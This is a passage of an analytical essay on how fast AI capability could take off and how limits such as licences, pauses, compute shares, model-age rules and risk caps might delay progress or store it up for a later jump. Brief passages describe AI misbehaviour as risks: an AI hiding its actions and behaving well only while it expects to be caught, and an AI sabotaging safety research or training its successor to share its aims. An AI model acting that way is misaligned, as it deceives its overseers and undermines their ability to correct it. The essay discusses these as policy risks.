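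A lawful change in the rules, such as licensing an AI to practise medicine, can be very different from an AI ignoring the rules. Suppose a model can competently handle 80% of consultations by the time a regulator licenses it. If clinics adopt it at an even pace over five years, its share of consultations rises by 16 percentage points a year. If they have prepared in advance and all adopt it within one year, its share rises by 80 points in that year. Questions of liability and the need to reorganise clinics make the slower path more likely.

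The licence doesn't immediately make the model a better doctor, although the model may improve faster once it can learn from its patients' results. Its effect jumps only if it is adopted quickly. The model also wouldn't have evaded the licensing rules just by becoming better at medicine. That would take other skills, such as hacking or persuasion, and a model with those skills would be dangerous for reasons that have little to do with medicine.

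### How far experiments slow a superior intelligence

Experiments take time, so an AI given a laboratory would not reach its full potential at once. Luuk built a simulation to study how much a more intelligent researcher could speed up experimentation. The simulated researcher chooses among 100 hypotheses that might be useful and, in most scenarios, several times as many that are certain to be useless. It tests one at a time and can test some only after confirming others. A hypothesis counts as productive if accepting it improves the researcher's overall score.

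Intelligence, written β (beta), is the probability that the researcher picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses are productive, the chance that the next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a regular researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If half the hypotheses are productive, the researchers' chances of success are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligence is about 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is productive, it is about 8.3 times as fast. With these values of β, it can never be more than nine times as fast, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

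In the six scenarios, the researcher begins with either 70% or 10% of the useful knowledge. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two of the scenarios, ten important hypotheses also need official approval. Testing these takes 20 times as long in the digital scenario and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table shows the average time, over 100 runs, that the researcher takes to make every improvement it can find.

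| Scenario | Regular researcher | Superintelligent researcher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known, no useless hypotheses, fast tests | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| 70% known, three useless hypotheses for each real one, fast tests | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| 10% known, nine useless for each real one, digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
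| 10% known, nine useless for each real one, physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| The same with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The 1.8-fold result comes from an easy problem with fast tests, so it doesn't measure how much physical experiments hold back a superintelligence. With slow physical tests, the superintelligence gets almost the full ninefold advantage, but the tests still limit how quickly it can finish. Even a perfect researcher, which always picks the best hypothesis, needs 902 units of time in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This difference follows almost directly from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long.

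If each physical test took a month, the regular researcher would need about seven years, the superintelligence about ten months, and the perfect researcher nine months. Luuk's is therefore a good argument against a takeoff of days or weeks in any field that depends on a series of slow experiments. But fitting seven years of research into ten months would still be a very large change, which many people would call a jump.

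The simulation's most important weakness is its assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. Luuk acknowledges that a superintelligence might invent better instruments, which could make later experiments much faster. Real experiments can also provide evidence about many hypotheses at once, and a large laboratory can run many experiments in parallel. Luuk replies that new instruments need testing too, and that running more trials in parallel doesn't shorten a trial that takes a year. The ninefold ceiling also depends on the chosen values. Against a "naive" researcher with a β of 0.009, the superintelligence is 55 times faster in the physical scenario. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields are an exception, since tests there can be very fast.

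Luuk also claims that withholding knowledge delays even a superintelligence, but the table gives little support for this. With fast tests and no approvals, the superintelligence finishes sooner when it starts with 10% of the knowledge than when it starts with 70% and has to sort through useless hypotheses. Those scenarios also differ in other ways, and Luuk mentions a more careful comparison in which less knowledge did slow the search, but doesn't give the figures.

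In the digital scenarios, removing approvals makes the regular researcher 1.6 times faster and the superintelligence 4.9 times faster, because the superintelligence spends most of its time waiting for permission, while the regular researcher wastes most of its time on bad ideas. Luuk concludes that approvals are an effective safeguard against very able systems. The same figures also imply, though Luuk doesn't say so, that lifting approvals has a much larger effect if governments wait until systems are very able.

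An AI without a laboratory could do some work in advance that would speed up progress once it got access to one. If it had designed 50 unrelated drugs, a big enough laboratory could begin testing all of them on the first day. But if each experiment depended on the result of the one before, the AI could prepare only the first few steps, and after that the speed of the experiments would limit progress.

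### Fixing wide access early

"Locking in" can also mean granting an AI wide access early and keeping it in place. This prevents unused ability from building up behind an access limit, but any later gain in ability affects the world immediately.

Suppose 1,000 companies let an AI assistant make payments and change their software, and the permissions apply to whichever model runs the product. If the developer switches to a much more capable model, all 1,000 companies get it on the same day. If the permissions instead expire whenever the model changes, and the companies renew them at an even pace over six months, about 167 companies switch each month. The first companies to switch can then discover problems before the rest are exposed to them.

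Giving AI systems wide access to the world early on is safest if their ability grows in small steps. People then encounter each kind of failure while the systems are still too weak to do much damage, and can improve their defences before the next upgrade. But if ability jumps when systems already have wide access, their effects on the world jump too, and people have no time to respond.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to distrust a long record of safe use. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because people would probably catch it, but one that is certain it can hide everything may act very differently. Years of experience with the weaker system could therefore persuade people to keep permissions that are dangerous for its successor to have.

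According to Luuk, a fast catastrophe requires a superintelligent system that has or quickly acquires the necessary knowledge, quickly gains control of something dangerous, and uses it harmfully. If AI is given wide access early, the condition about control can be met before a superintelligent system exists. Luuk is most concerned about actions that take effect at machine speed, such as financial transfers and changes to cloud computing systems, because people might have no time to intervene. Companies also have commercial reasons to give AI more permissions and remove approvals that slow it down, so wide access may be hard to reverse even if nobody intended it to be permanent.

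Luuk recommends that AI systems only give advice by default, and that people explicitly approve any power to act. Millions of people could still use these systems, and society could get used to what AI can do without automatically giving each new model all the access the last one had.

Regulators would face the same choice when licensing medical AI. If a licence covered every later version of a model, patients would benefit from each improvement immediately, but a serious new fault could also reach all of them on the first day. If it covered only one version, regulators could examine each upgrade first, but patients would be using an older model than the best available, and the faster AI improved, the further behind they would be.

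## Limits on using AI for AI research

Limiting the use of AI in AI research affects takeoff more directly than any other limit, because the main reason to expect a fast takeoff is feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. By late 2026 AI was already doing much of this research. The *Technical primer* published in November by the British government's AI Security Institute reports that AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The effect of a limit depends on how strong the feedback would be without it.

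### When feedback builds on itself

Better AI speeds up research, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare these two effects using r, the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Software here means everything apart from chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Once AI has automated AI research, a doubling is any improvement that helps this research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

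If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI doing the work is also twice as productive, so doublings arrive at a constant rate. They speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the previous one. The table applies this formula, assuming that AI has just fully automated AI research, nobody adds chips, and the first doubling takes a month.

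| r | Length of the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.3 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.7 months | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.6 months | 2.7 months |

Feedback that fades can still produce fast progress for a while. With an r of 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the yearly improvement of the best AI systems when they wrote, including gains from new chips. They also point out that r is unlikely to be exactly 1 by chance, but people might keep growth near a constant rate by adding barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, as many governments did with Covid restrictions.

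Estimates of r come from comparing past software progress with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. But these figures come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. Eth and Davidson's best guess is between 1 and 4 under those conditions, and they lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. Depending on where r falls in that lower range, the result could be an 85-year wait or a takeoff that ends by the summer.

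A limited supply of chips slows AI research because researchers need chips for experiments. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. However, Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must.

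The other main obstacle is the time it takes to train each new model, which can be several months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total training time never exceeds 20 months, however many runs there are. If each takes 75% as long, the total never exceeds eight months.

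### How strong the feedback was in late 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) estimates whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more chips or researchers. For this to happen, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: how much algorithms improve as research effort grows, how much research effort grows as models improve, and how much models improve as algorithms do. The paper measures models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It puts the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5, so a model that scores one point higher would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

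Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual rise in productivity was about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave the engineers little clear benefit. Sixteen successive rises of 9% make a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so on these figures the feedback was too weak to sustain itself.

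The margin is not very reassuring. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the benefit of each extra point rose steadily from zero, the latest points would be worth about twice the average, which would put them above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the first quantity, which would lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

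An acceleration could also be temporary. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half, even if that process becomes free. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will be better at some parts of research than at others. They also think AI may get much better at AI research and other easily checked work, such as mathematics, before it gets much better at most other jobs.

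Newer evidence suggests that the feedback has become stronger. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

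Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics attribute the progress to Anthropic's spending on compute, which grew even faster. METR considered and rejected this explanation. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public. Even if METR is right, a doubling of speed doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself, since Anthropic was still adding chips. But it does suggest that the research feedback a limit would restrain is now substantial.

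### Pauses and compute shares

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on ways to pace automated AI research. About a week later, the AI Futures Project published four options for domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. The project suggests starting with the simplest option and moving towards those that would work better but are harder to run.

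The simplest limit is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training or experiments. A pause adds time at the level of ability AI has reached when the pause begins. It doesn't slow the later stages, which go faster if chips have accumulated during the pause. The AI Futures Project considers the pause a stopgap until the government can introduce rules that allow training to resume.

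Companies could prepare for a pause by generating and storing large amounts of training data. During the pause, their human engineers could keep reducing the compute needed to run models, so that the same chips could run more AI researchers when it ended.

Another option is to require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to particular uses. For example, they might have to use 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors with about as much access as employees would check that companies comply. The minimums would weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because they would leave less compute for experiments, training and the AI systems that help with research.

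A company might relabel capability research as safety research, and much real research mixes the two. Compulsory publication is meant to make relabeling unprofitable, because the company would pay for the research and its rivals would get the results. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their most advanced models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some exceptions for secrets such as a model's design, and raise the share once the system worked.

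The 70% share has a different loophole. A company could sell computing time to a customer that used it to generate training data, then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would rely on auditors, whistleblowers and heavy penalties to enforce both bans.

### Using only older models

Instead of setting compute shares, a government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. Companies could still train the best models they could. This wait would be far longer than the 14 days Anthropic now waits, or the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

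When progress speeds up, a fixed wait holds research back more, just as a fixed delay before release hides more progress from the public. The rule therefore has little effect if takeoff is slow, so people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to oppose it.

Gan's model of takeoff, with the same assumptions as before and each rule starting when takeoff does, gives a rough comparison. The calculation for the compute shares uses the AI Futures Project's assumption that safety research helps capability as much as another 5% of compute would, so effective research compute falls from half of the total to a tenth. For the waiting periods, research speed depends on the best model that is old enough to use.

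| Rule | Months to reach the middle of the scale | Months spent on the second half | Month in which takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18 |
| Full pause for the first 12 months only | 21.1 | 2.1 | 23.2 |
| Compute shares | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| Models at least three months old | 17.1 | 4.5 | 21.6 |
| Models at least nine months old | 19.6 | 6.0 | 25.6 |

The compute shares add more than nine months to the first half of takeoff but less than one month to the second. They slow research by a constant factor of about 2.2, and most of the delay comes early because the first half is longer even without them. By the second half, growth in the total stock of chips has made up for much of the restriction. The nine-month rule delays the end of takeoff by less than the compute shares do, but it doubles the length of the second half. Even the three-month rule lengthens the second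 half more than the shares do.

The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but in the AI Futures Project's own modelling, the age rule also allows faster progress than compute shares at low levels of ability and slower progress at high ones. That favours the age rule if most of the danger comes late. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits make sense once AI can fully automate coding. Starting earlier would lengthen the time before takeoff more than it would lengthen takeoff itself.

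An age rule is hard to define because auditors would have to decide when a model was helping with AI research and when it was doing something else, such as testing or safety work. Better tools and more copies could also make an old model more useful without new training, so the rule may need to restrict these improvements too if it is to stay effective.

### Releasing models before using them for research

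Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, according to Inc. Russia's account of a letter from the AI Security Institute to the British prime minister. A minimum age for models used in AI research could reverse this order. If the minimum is nine months, a company that finishes a model in January and releases it in April can't use it for AI research until October. For the six months after release, the public has a newer model than the company's research department. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap".

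Society would then have some experience of each model before it helped build its successors. Users could find faults that the company's tests had missed, and governments could see how the model affected jobs and security. Outsiders could also more easily predict how quickly AI research was about to speed up, because they would already have used the model behind the speedup. The public would be less likely to face several generations of progress at once.

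This only works if companies release their models before the nine months are up. A company might withhold one because it was dangerous, or because foreign rivals could learn from its answers. In that case, the rule would still slow research feedback, but it would do much less to help society adapt.

The waiting period also delays when an AI system could sabotage safety research or train its successor to share its aims. If the system shows signs during the nine months that it would do either, the company could notice them before giving it the opportunity.

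### A cap on risk

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit risk directly, because slowing AI down is only a means of making it safer. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe in the coming months, and the government would require each company to keep its risk below a maximum, such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project admits this is enormously high but believes a full-speed takeoff would be much worse.

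A cap like this adds time when the danger is greatest, which is probably late in takeoff. It also lets a company with a strong safety case go faster, which rewards companies for reducing risk in other ways, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaves or adopting an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer.

This approach depends on the assessors, who would have to forecast an unprecedented event while companies pressed them for lower estimates. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to do with a fixed share of compute. Because assessors would look mainly at near-term danger, companies might neglect safety research that takes years to produce results.

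### What happens when the rules end

All four options can lead to a burst of faster progress when they are lifted. If the government abolished the compute shares when AI reached the middle of the scale, research would immediately become 2.2 times faster. By Gan's equation, the second half of takeoff would then take 1.8 months, compared with 2.9 if there had never been a limit. Abolishing the nine-month rule at the same level of ability would also make research about twice as fast, and the second half would take 2.3 months. This is slightly longer than with the compute shares because AI would have reached the middle of the scale sooner, when there were fewer chips.

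Abolishing the age rule becomes more dangerous as takeoff continues, because the gap between the newest model and the newest permitted one keeps growing. Near the end of the scale, lifting the rule would make research more than four times as fast. A government could reduce the jump by shortening the waiting period gradually.

A cap on risk also stores up progress, though less obviously. If the cap disappeared, a company that had adopted the safer, less efficient algorithm could return to the dangerous one, which would be like having ten times as much compute for the same work. But the company would gain less by switching back if it had learned to use the safer algorithm more efficiently, as it might have.

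The AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules could last only about a year before China caught up, unless China adopted similar rules. Such a short period would leave a much smaller overhang of unused compute than the project's ten-year international plan. But it would also make a sudden end to the rules more likely, since the United States would want to speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

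Hyperdimensional objects to the tendency to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. It supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, but points out that developers have long used AI to improve AI and that restrictions could harm economic growth and national security. This objection is stronger against a rule that covers every use of a recent model in research, including simple coding help, than against a cap on risk, which would still allow harmless uses.

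### Redirecting resources after a threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would not limit automated AI research yet. Its paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government and AI companies first agree on thresholds for which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work, such as running existing models for more customers, developing new applications, making AI research safer, or strengthening society's defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

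The proposal resembles compute shares that take effect only when the danger appears. It would slow only the later part of takeoff, though the Institute for Progress says AI might still improve much faster than today. Companies would keep buying chips because they could still sell access to their models, so compute would accumulate as it does under the compute shares. But the argument that a jump is harmful depends on nothing else adapting in the meantime, and this plan would spend some of the redirected resources on adaptation.

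The main weakness of a limit that takes effect at a threshold is that somebody has to notice when a company crosses it. According to the Institute for Progress, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the speed-up at Anthropic is clear only when one counts its unreleased models. Regulators who tested only public models could therefore learn months late that a company had crossed the threshold. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how their internal models compare with their public ones and how much research they delegate to AI, but it would leave disclosure voluntary.

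## The gradualist objection

The gradualist argument is based mostly on how developers behave when they are free to build whatever is profitable, so it is strongest when developers are unrestrained. It is unclear how much of the argument still holds when limits deliberately restrain them.

### Why a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives the best-known version of the argument. Because a powerful AI would be extremely valuable, many developers look for every profitable improvement. A slightly worse version of a system is easier to build, so somebody builds it first. It is nearly as useful, so it changes the world nearly as much. The same reasoning applies to each earlier version, back to the present. If it holds at every step, neither AI's ability nor its effects should jump.

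Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be fast by ordinary standards. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly five times the recent rate. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

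Christiano applied the same reasoning to research feedback in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. He suggested that AI might make AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again six months later, and again three months after that. AI would overtake human researchers when it was improving about as fast as they could improve it, which might mean doubling in a year, before it could double in ten seconds. Similarly, if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, one built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the explosion would have started with the earlier system.

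Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bases its safety plans on a related assumption, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call approximate continuity in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. They make no assumption about how fast capabilities will advance in calendar time, because they find it plausible that automated research will set off runaway feedback.

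The assumption matters to Shah and colleagues for practical reasons. If each generation of AI is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can test their safety methods on it, find out which of their beliefs were wrong, and plan for the next few generations instead of an arbitrarily capable system. They think developers would very likely have missed some major problem if a single step led from today's chatbots to an AI that made all human work obsolete.

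### How often technologies have jumped

Gradualists often appeal to the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) is the most thorough attempt to count jumps, covering 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. It measures each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, it delivers 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

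AI Impacts counted 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 14 were larger than a century and clearly out of line with the earlier trend. Ten events caused all 14, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. That figure overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain one. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8%.

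The study also offers some support for a more specific gradualist claim, that what people are really trying to improve tends to improve smoothly. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely each one matched the purpose of the work. People value large ships, for example, but few build a ship merely to have a large one. The amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day is much closer to the purpose of a cotton gin.

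| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Anything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Trends in features jumped in 17 of 24 cases, and other trends jumped in 3 of 14. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. The energy released per kilogram of explosive jumped by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. However, the samples are small, and some of the counted jumps may only reflect patchy records.

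The study's two AI cases, the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, show no jump of ten years or more. But ten years is a very high threshold in a field that moves this fast. In the earlier example of a two-year cap on compute, a sixteenfold rise delivers two years of ordinary growth in three months. By AI Impacts' method that is a jump of at most 1.75 years, well below the threshold. The study is reasonable evidence that century-sized leaps are rare, but it provides almost no evidence about jumps of the size that a limit might cause.

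### Precursors that achieve nothing

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have precursors. In his debate with Christiano, he said that one can always find them in hindsight, but that they may have had no noticeable effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced almost no power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not prototypes that flew 80% slower. He also asks where to find the company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and now has 10% of its value.

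The idea dates back to at least 1959, when the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Shah and colleagues cite, suggested that a mechanical brain might be of little use until it was close to some critical size. If so, only a short interval would separate having no very good machine from having a great many exceedingly good ones.

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reactor to show how a smooth change can cross a threshold. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.1% smaller than the last, but if each is 0.1% larger, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. He thinks self-improving AI will behave the same way, so a mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or an hour, before a great one.

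How soon a threshold matters depends on how long each generation takes. After 100 generations, the two reactions differ by only about 22%. A neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but a generation in AI research may need new experiments and a training run. The closest equivalent of the reactor's threshold is the point where Eth and Davidson's r equals 1. Below it feedback fades, and above it feedback builds on itself. By the formula given earlier, if the first doubling of software takes a month, a thousandfold improvement takes 14.5 months when r is 0.9 and 7.7 months when it is 1.1. Crossing the threshold greatly changes the long-run outcome, but it only about halves the time needed for the first thousandfold improvement.

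Christiano also doubts that the best systems in a field often lack just one crucial technique. Learning the right technique can make an individual project suddenly start working, but the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He thinks AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, pulled ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers and small teams. He expected developers to invest trillions of dollars in AI, which would keep a new entrant from pulling ahead in the same way.

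Yudkowsky replies that investors often overlook the technology that turns out to matter. Spending on the Wright Flyer was trivial compared with total spending on transport, and the decisive AI might similarly be an odd prototype that receives little of a trillion-dollar industry's money. He accuses Christiano of assuming a world without secrets, where everyone already knows which research will be profitable and has already funded it.

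Progress in AI coding has so far followed Christiano's account. In 2021 he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large increase in programming speed well before any catastrophe. AI has since taken over, in stages, much of the coding in AI research. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who said at the time that he would be only mildly surprised by ten years of important AI without general intelligence. Christiano complains that a view compatible with almost anything until the last moment deserves little credit when ordinary things happen. That complaint is fair, but the view could still be right about the last moment even though it is hard to test.

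### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence itself has a threshold is our own species. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain machinery but less than 10% of our effect on the world. Natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping flint and outwitting other people, and those brains turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power stations. Since this took only a modest number of new genes, some small changes in design must bring enormous changes in ability.

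Christiano answers that chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing selected them for being useful. Evolution smoothly changes the traits it selects for, but other traits can change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness directly. If generality is valuable, they will give up speed or money to get it as early as they can, and the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky thinks this explains only why AI *might* develop differently. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change at some point produced a huge gain, and AI researchers could find such a change too.

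A single case can't settle this, but the comparison of human and chimpanzee culture bears directly on limits. Chimpanzees have very little culture. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through ten learners on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through twenty. A modest improvement in copying therefore lets much more knowledge accumulate. Perhaps our ancestors could have evolved this improvement long before they did, but it brought too little immediate benefit to the individuals who had it. Meanwhile their memory and social skills kept improving, so they could make much more use of better copying when it finally evolved.

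On this account, jumps come from simple, powerful changes that nobody pursues for a long time. Human researchers can neglect such changes too. Nearly all modern AI depends on neural networks, but most of the field dismissed them after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of early versions in 1969. If a neglected idea works better with more compute, delay also makes the eventual gain larger, because chips keep improving while the idea sits unused.

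The gradualist can reply that thousands of well-paid people now search for such ideas, so long neglect is much less likely than it was in 1969. This is a good reply as long as these people are allowed to use what they find.

### When everyone holds back

The gradualist argument starts from the premise that developers build every improvement that pays. A binding limit on every developer makes this false, because it forbids some of those improvements. The slightly worse version of a powerful system doesn't come first, since nobody may build that either. The limit prevents an earlier system from starting an intelligence explosion that would have taken a month, and the next system able to start one may need only a day.

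Christiano, the person most closely associated with the gradualist case, told Yudkowsky that a hard (abrupt) takeoff is "very likely" if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then one day become willing. He said this in passing, as an exception to his forecast, but it almost exactly describes a ban on using AI in AI research.

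A simple example shows why he would think so. Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year. AI could contribute a quarter of a unit now, and its potential contribution doubles every year. If developers use AI throughout, the total rises from 1.25 to 1.5, 2, 3 and then 5 units over four years, never growing by more than about two thirds in a year. If a ban keeps AI out of research for those four years, the total stays at 1 and then jumps to 5 on the day the ban ends. In practice the ban would also slow the growth of AI's potential, so it would take longer than four years to reach that point, but the jump would be just as large.

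A deliberate limit can resemble the neglected idea. In both cases, a change is available but unused while other inputs improve, so the eventual gain is larger. Whether that gain arrives suddenly depends on how easily developers can adopt the change. Once a limit is lifted, they could start using an existing model for research within days. A previously forbidden training technique might take weeks or months to get working well, since nobody would have had much practice with it. New data centres would take years to build, so lifting a limit on their construction would give developers very little they could use quickly.

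But a limit is in some ways less dangerous than an oversight, because people know about it. Nobody in 1970 could have measured how much progress the neglect of neural networks was delaying, or chosen when the neglect would end. A regulator can at least estimate how much progress a limit is delaying, warn people, and lift the limit in stages. The jump would also be less concentrated, because every developer can adopt a familiar technique on the day it becomes legal, whereas a new discovery usually starts with one team.

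Developers may still be surprised when a limit ends. While they can't train models beyond a certain size, they won't discover the improvements that only work above it, or the faults that only appear there. When the limit ends, they get the gains they expected and perhaps others as well.

A surge in spending could make the restart steeper. Christiano said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if spending leapt from $100 billion over the whole history of AI research to $1 trillion in a single year. He was commenting on investors, but those who had waited through a long moratorium might spend this way when it ended. The money would have to go on things that can be bought quickly, which again excludes most new data centres.

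DeepMind's version of continuity fares better because it relates ability to inputs instead of dates. If a cap ends and a laboratory's usable compute rises sixteenfold in three months, the inputs have not grown gradually, so the assumption does not apply. A resulting jump in ability would not refute it, because each of the four doublings in compute may still have brought a modest gain.

The laboratory could choose to restore most of the continuity. It could train a model with twice the old compute and test it before moving on to four times, eight times and sixteen times. If each round took three months, the sequence would take a year, about half as long as ordinary growth would have needed. But rivals could go straight to sixteen times. Competition makes progress smooth when there are no limits, but once a limit has ended, it means that a laboratory that moves gradually risks falling behind.

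### One developer or the whole field

In practice, very few limits apply to every developer. When only one developer holds back, the others keep building the slightly worse versions, so the gradualist argument still applies to the field as a whole.

In an invented example, the best model's ability doubles every six months, and the second-best developer is three months behind the leader. A limit then stops either the leader alone or every developer for a year. When it ends, those who stopped take three months to reach the level they could have reached by then without the limit.

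| Month | Best model with no limit | Best model if only the leader stops | Best model if everyone stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 141 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 200 | 141 | 100 |
| 9 | 283 | 200 | 100 |
| 12 | 400 | 283 | 100 |
| 15 | 566 | 400 | 400 |

Both limits leave the field at 400 in month 15, three months behind where it would have been. If only the leader stops, the best model never improves by more than the usual 41% in a quarter. If everyone stops, it becomes four times as capable in the last quarter. The leader's own staff see the same fourfold rise in both cases, but when only the leader has stopped, people outside the company see a laboratory catching up with existing models.

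The example suggests that the amount of progress a limit can store up for the whole field is roughly set by how long the limit lasts or how far behind the best developer outside it is, whichever is shorter. Once that developer catches up, the frontier moves again, and the field has only the developer's original lag to make up. A ten-year limit on one company with a rival three months behind therefore stores up three months of progress.

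By this rule and the AI Futures Project's estimate of the leading country's lead, a limit on that country alone could store up at most eight months of progress for the world, however long the limit lasted. A treaty covering every serious developer could store up much more. If it left out only rogue projects with 1% to 10% of the leader's compute, Carlsmith's catch-up times suggest it could hold back the frontier for roughly two to four and a half years.

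The rule depends on the outsiders keeping up their usual pace. They probably won't, since followers in Gan's model slow down when they have less to copy. If they slow down, the stored progress would keep growing. The rule also doesn't account for secrecy. If a military project secretly passed everyone else, the frontier would keep moving, but the public would still face a jump when it learned of the project.

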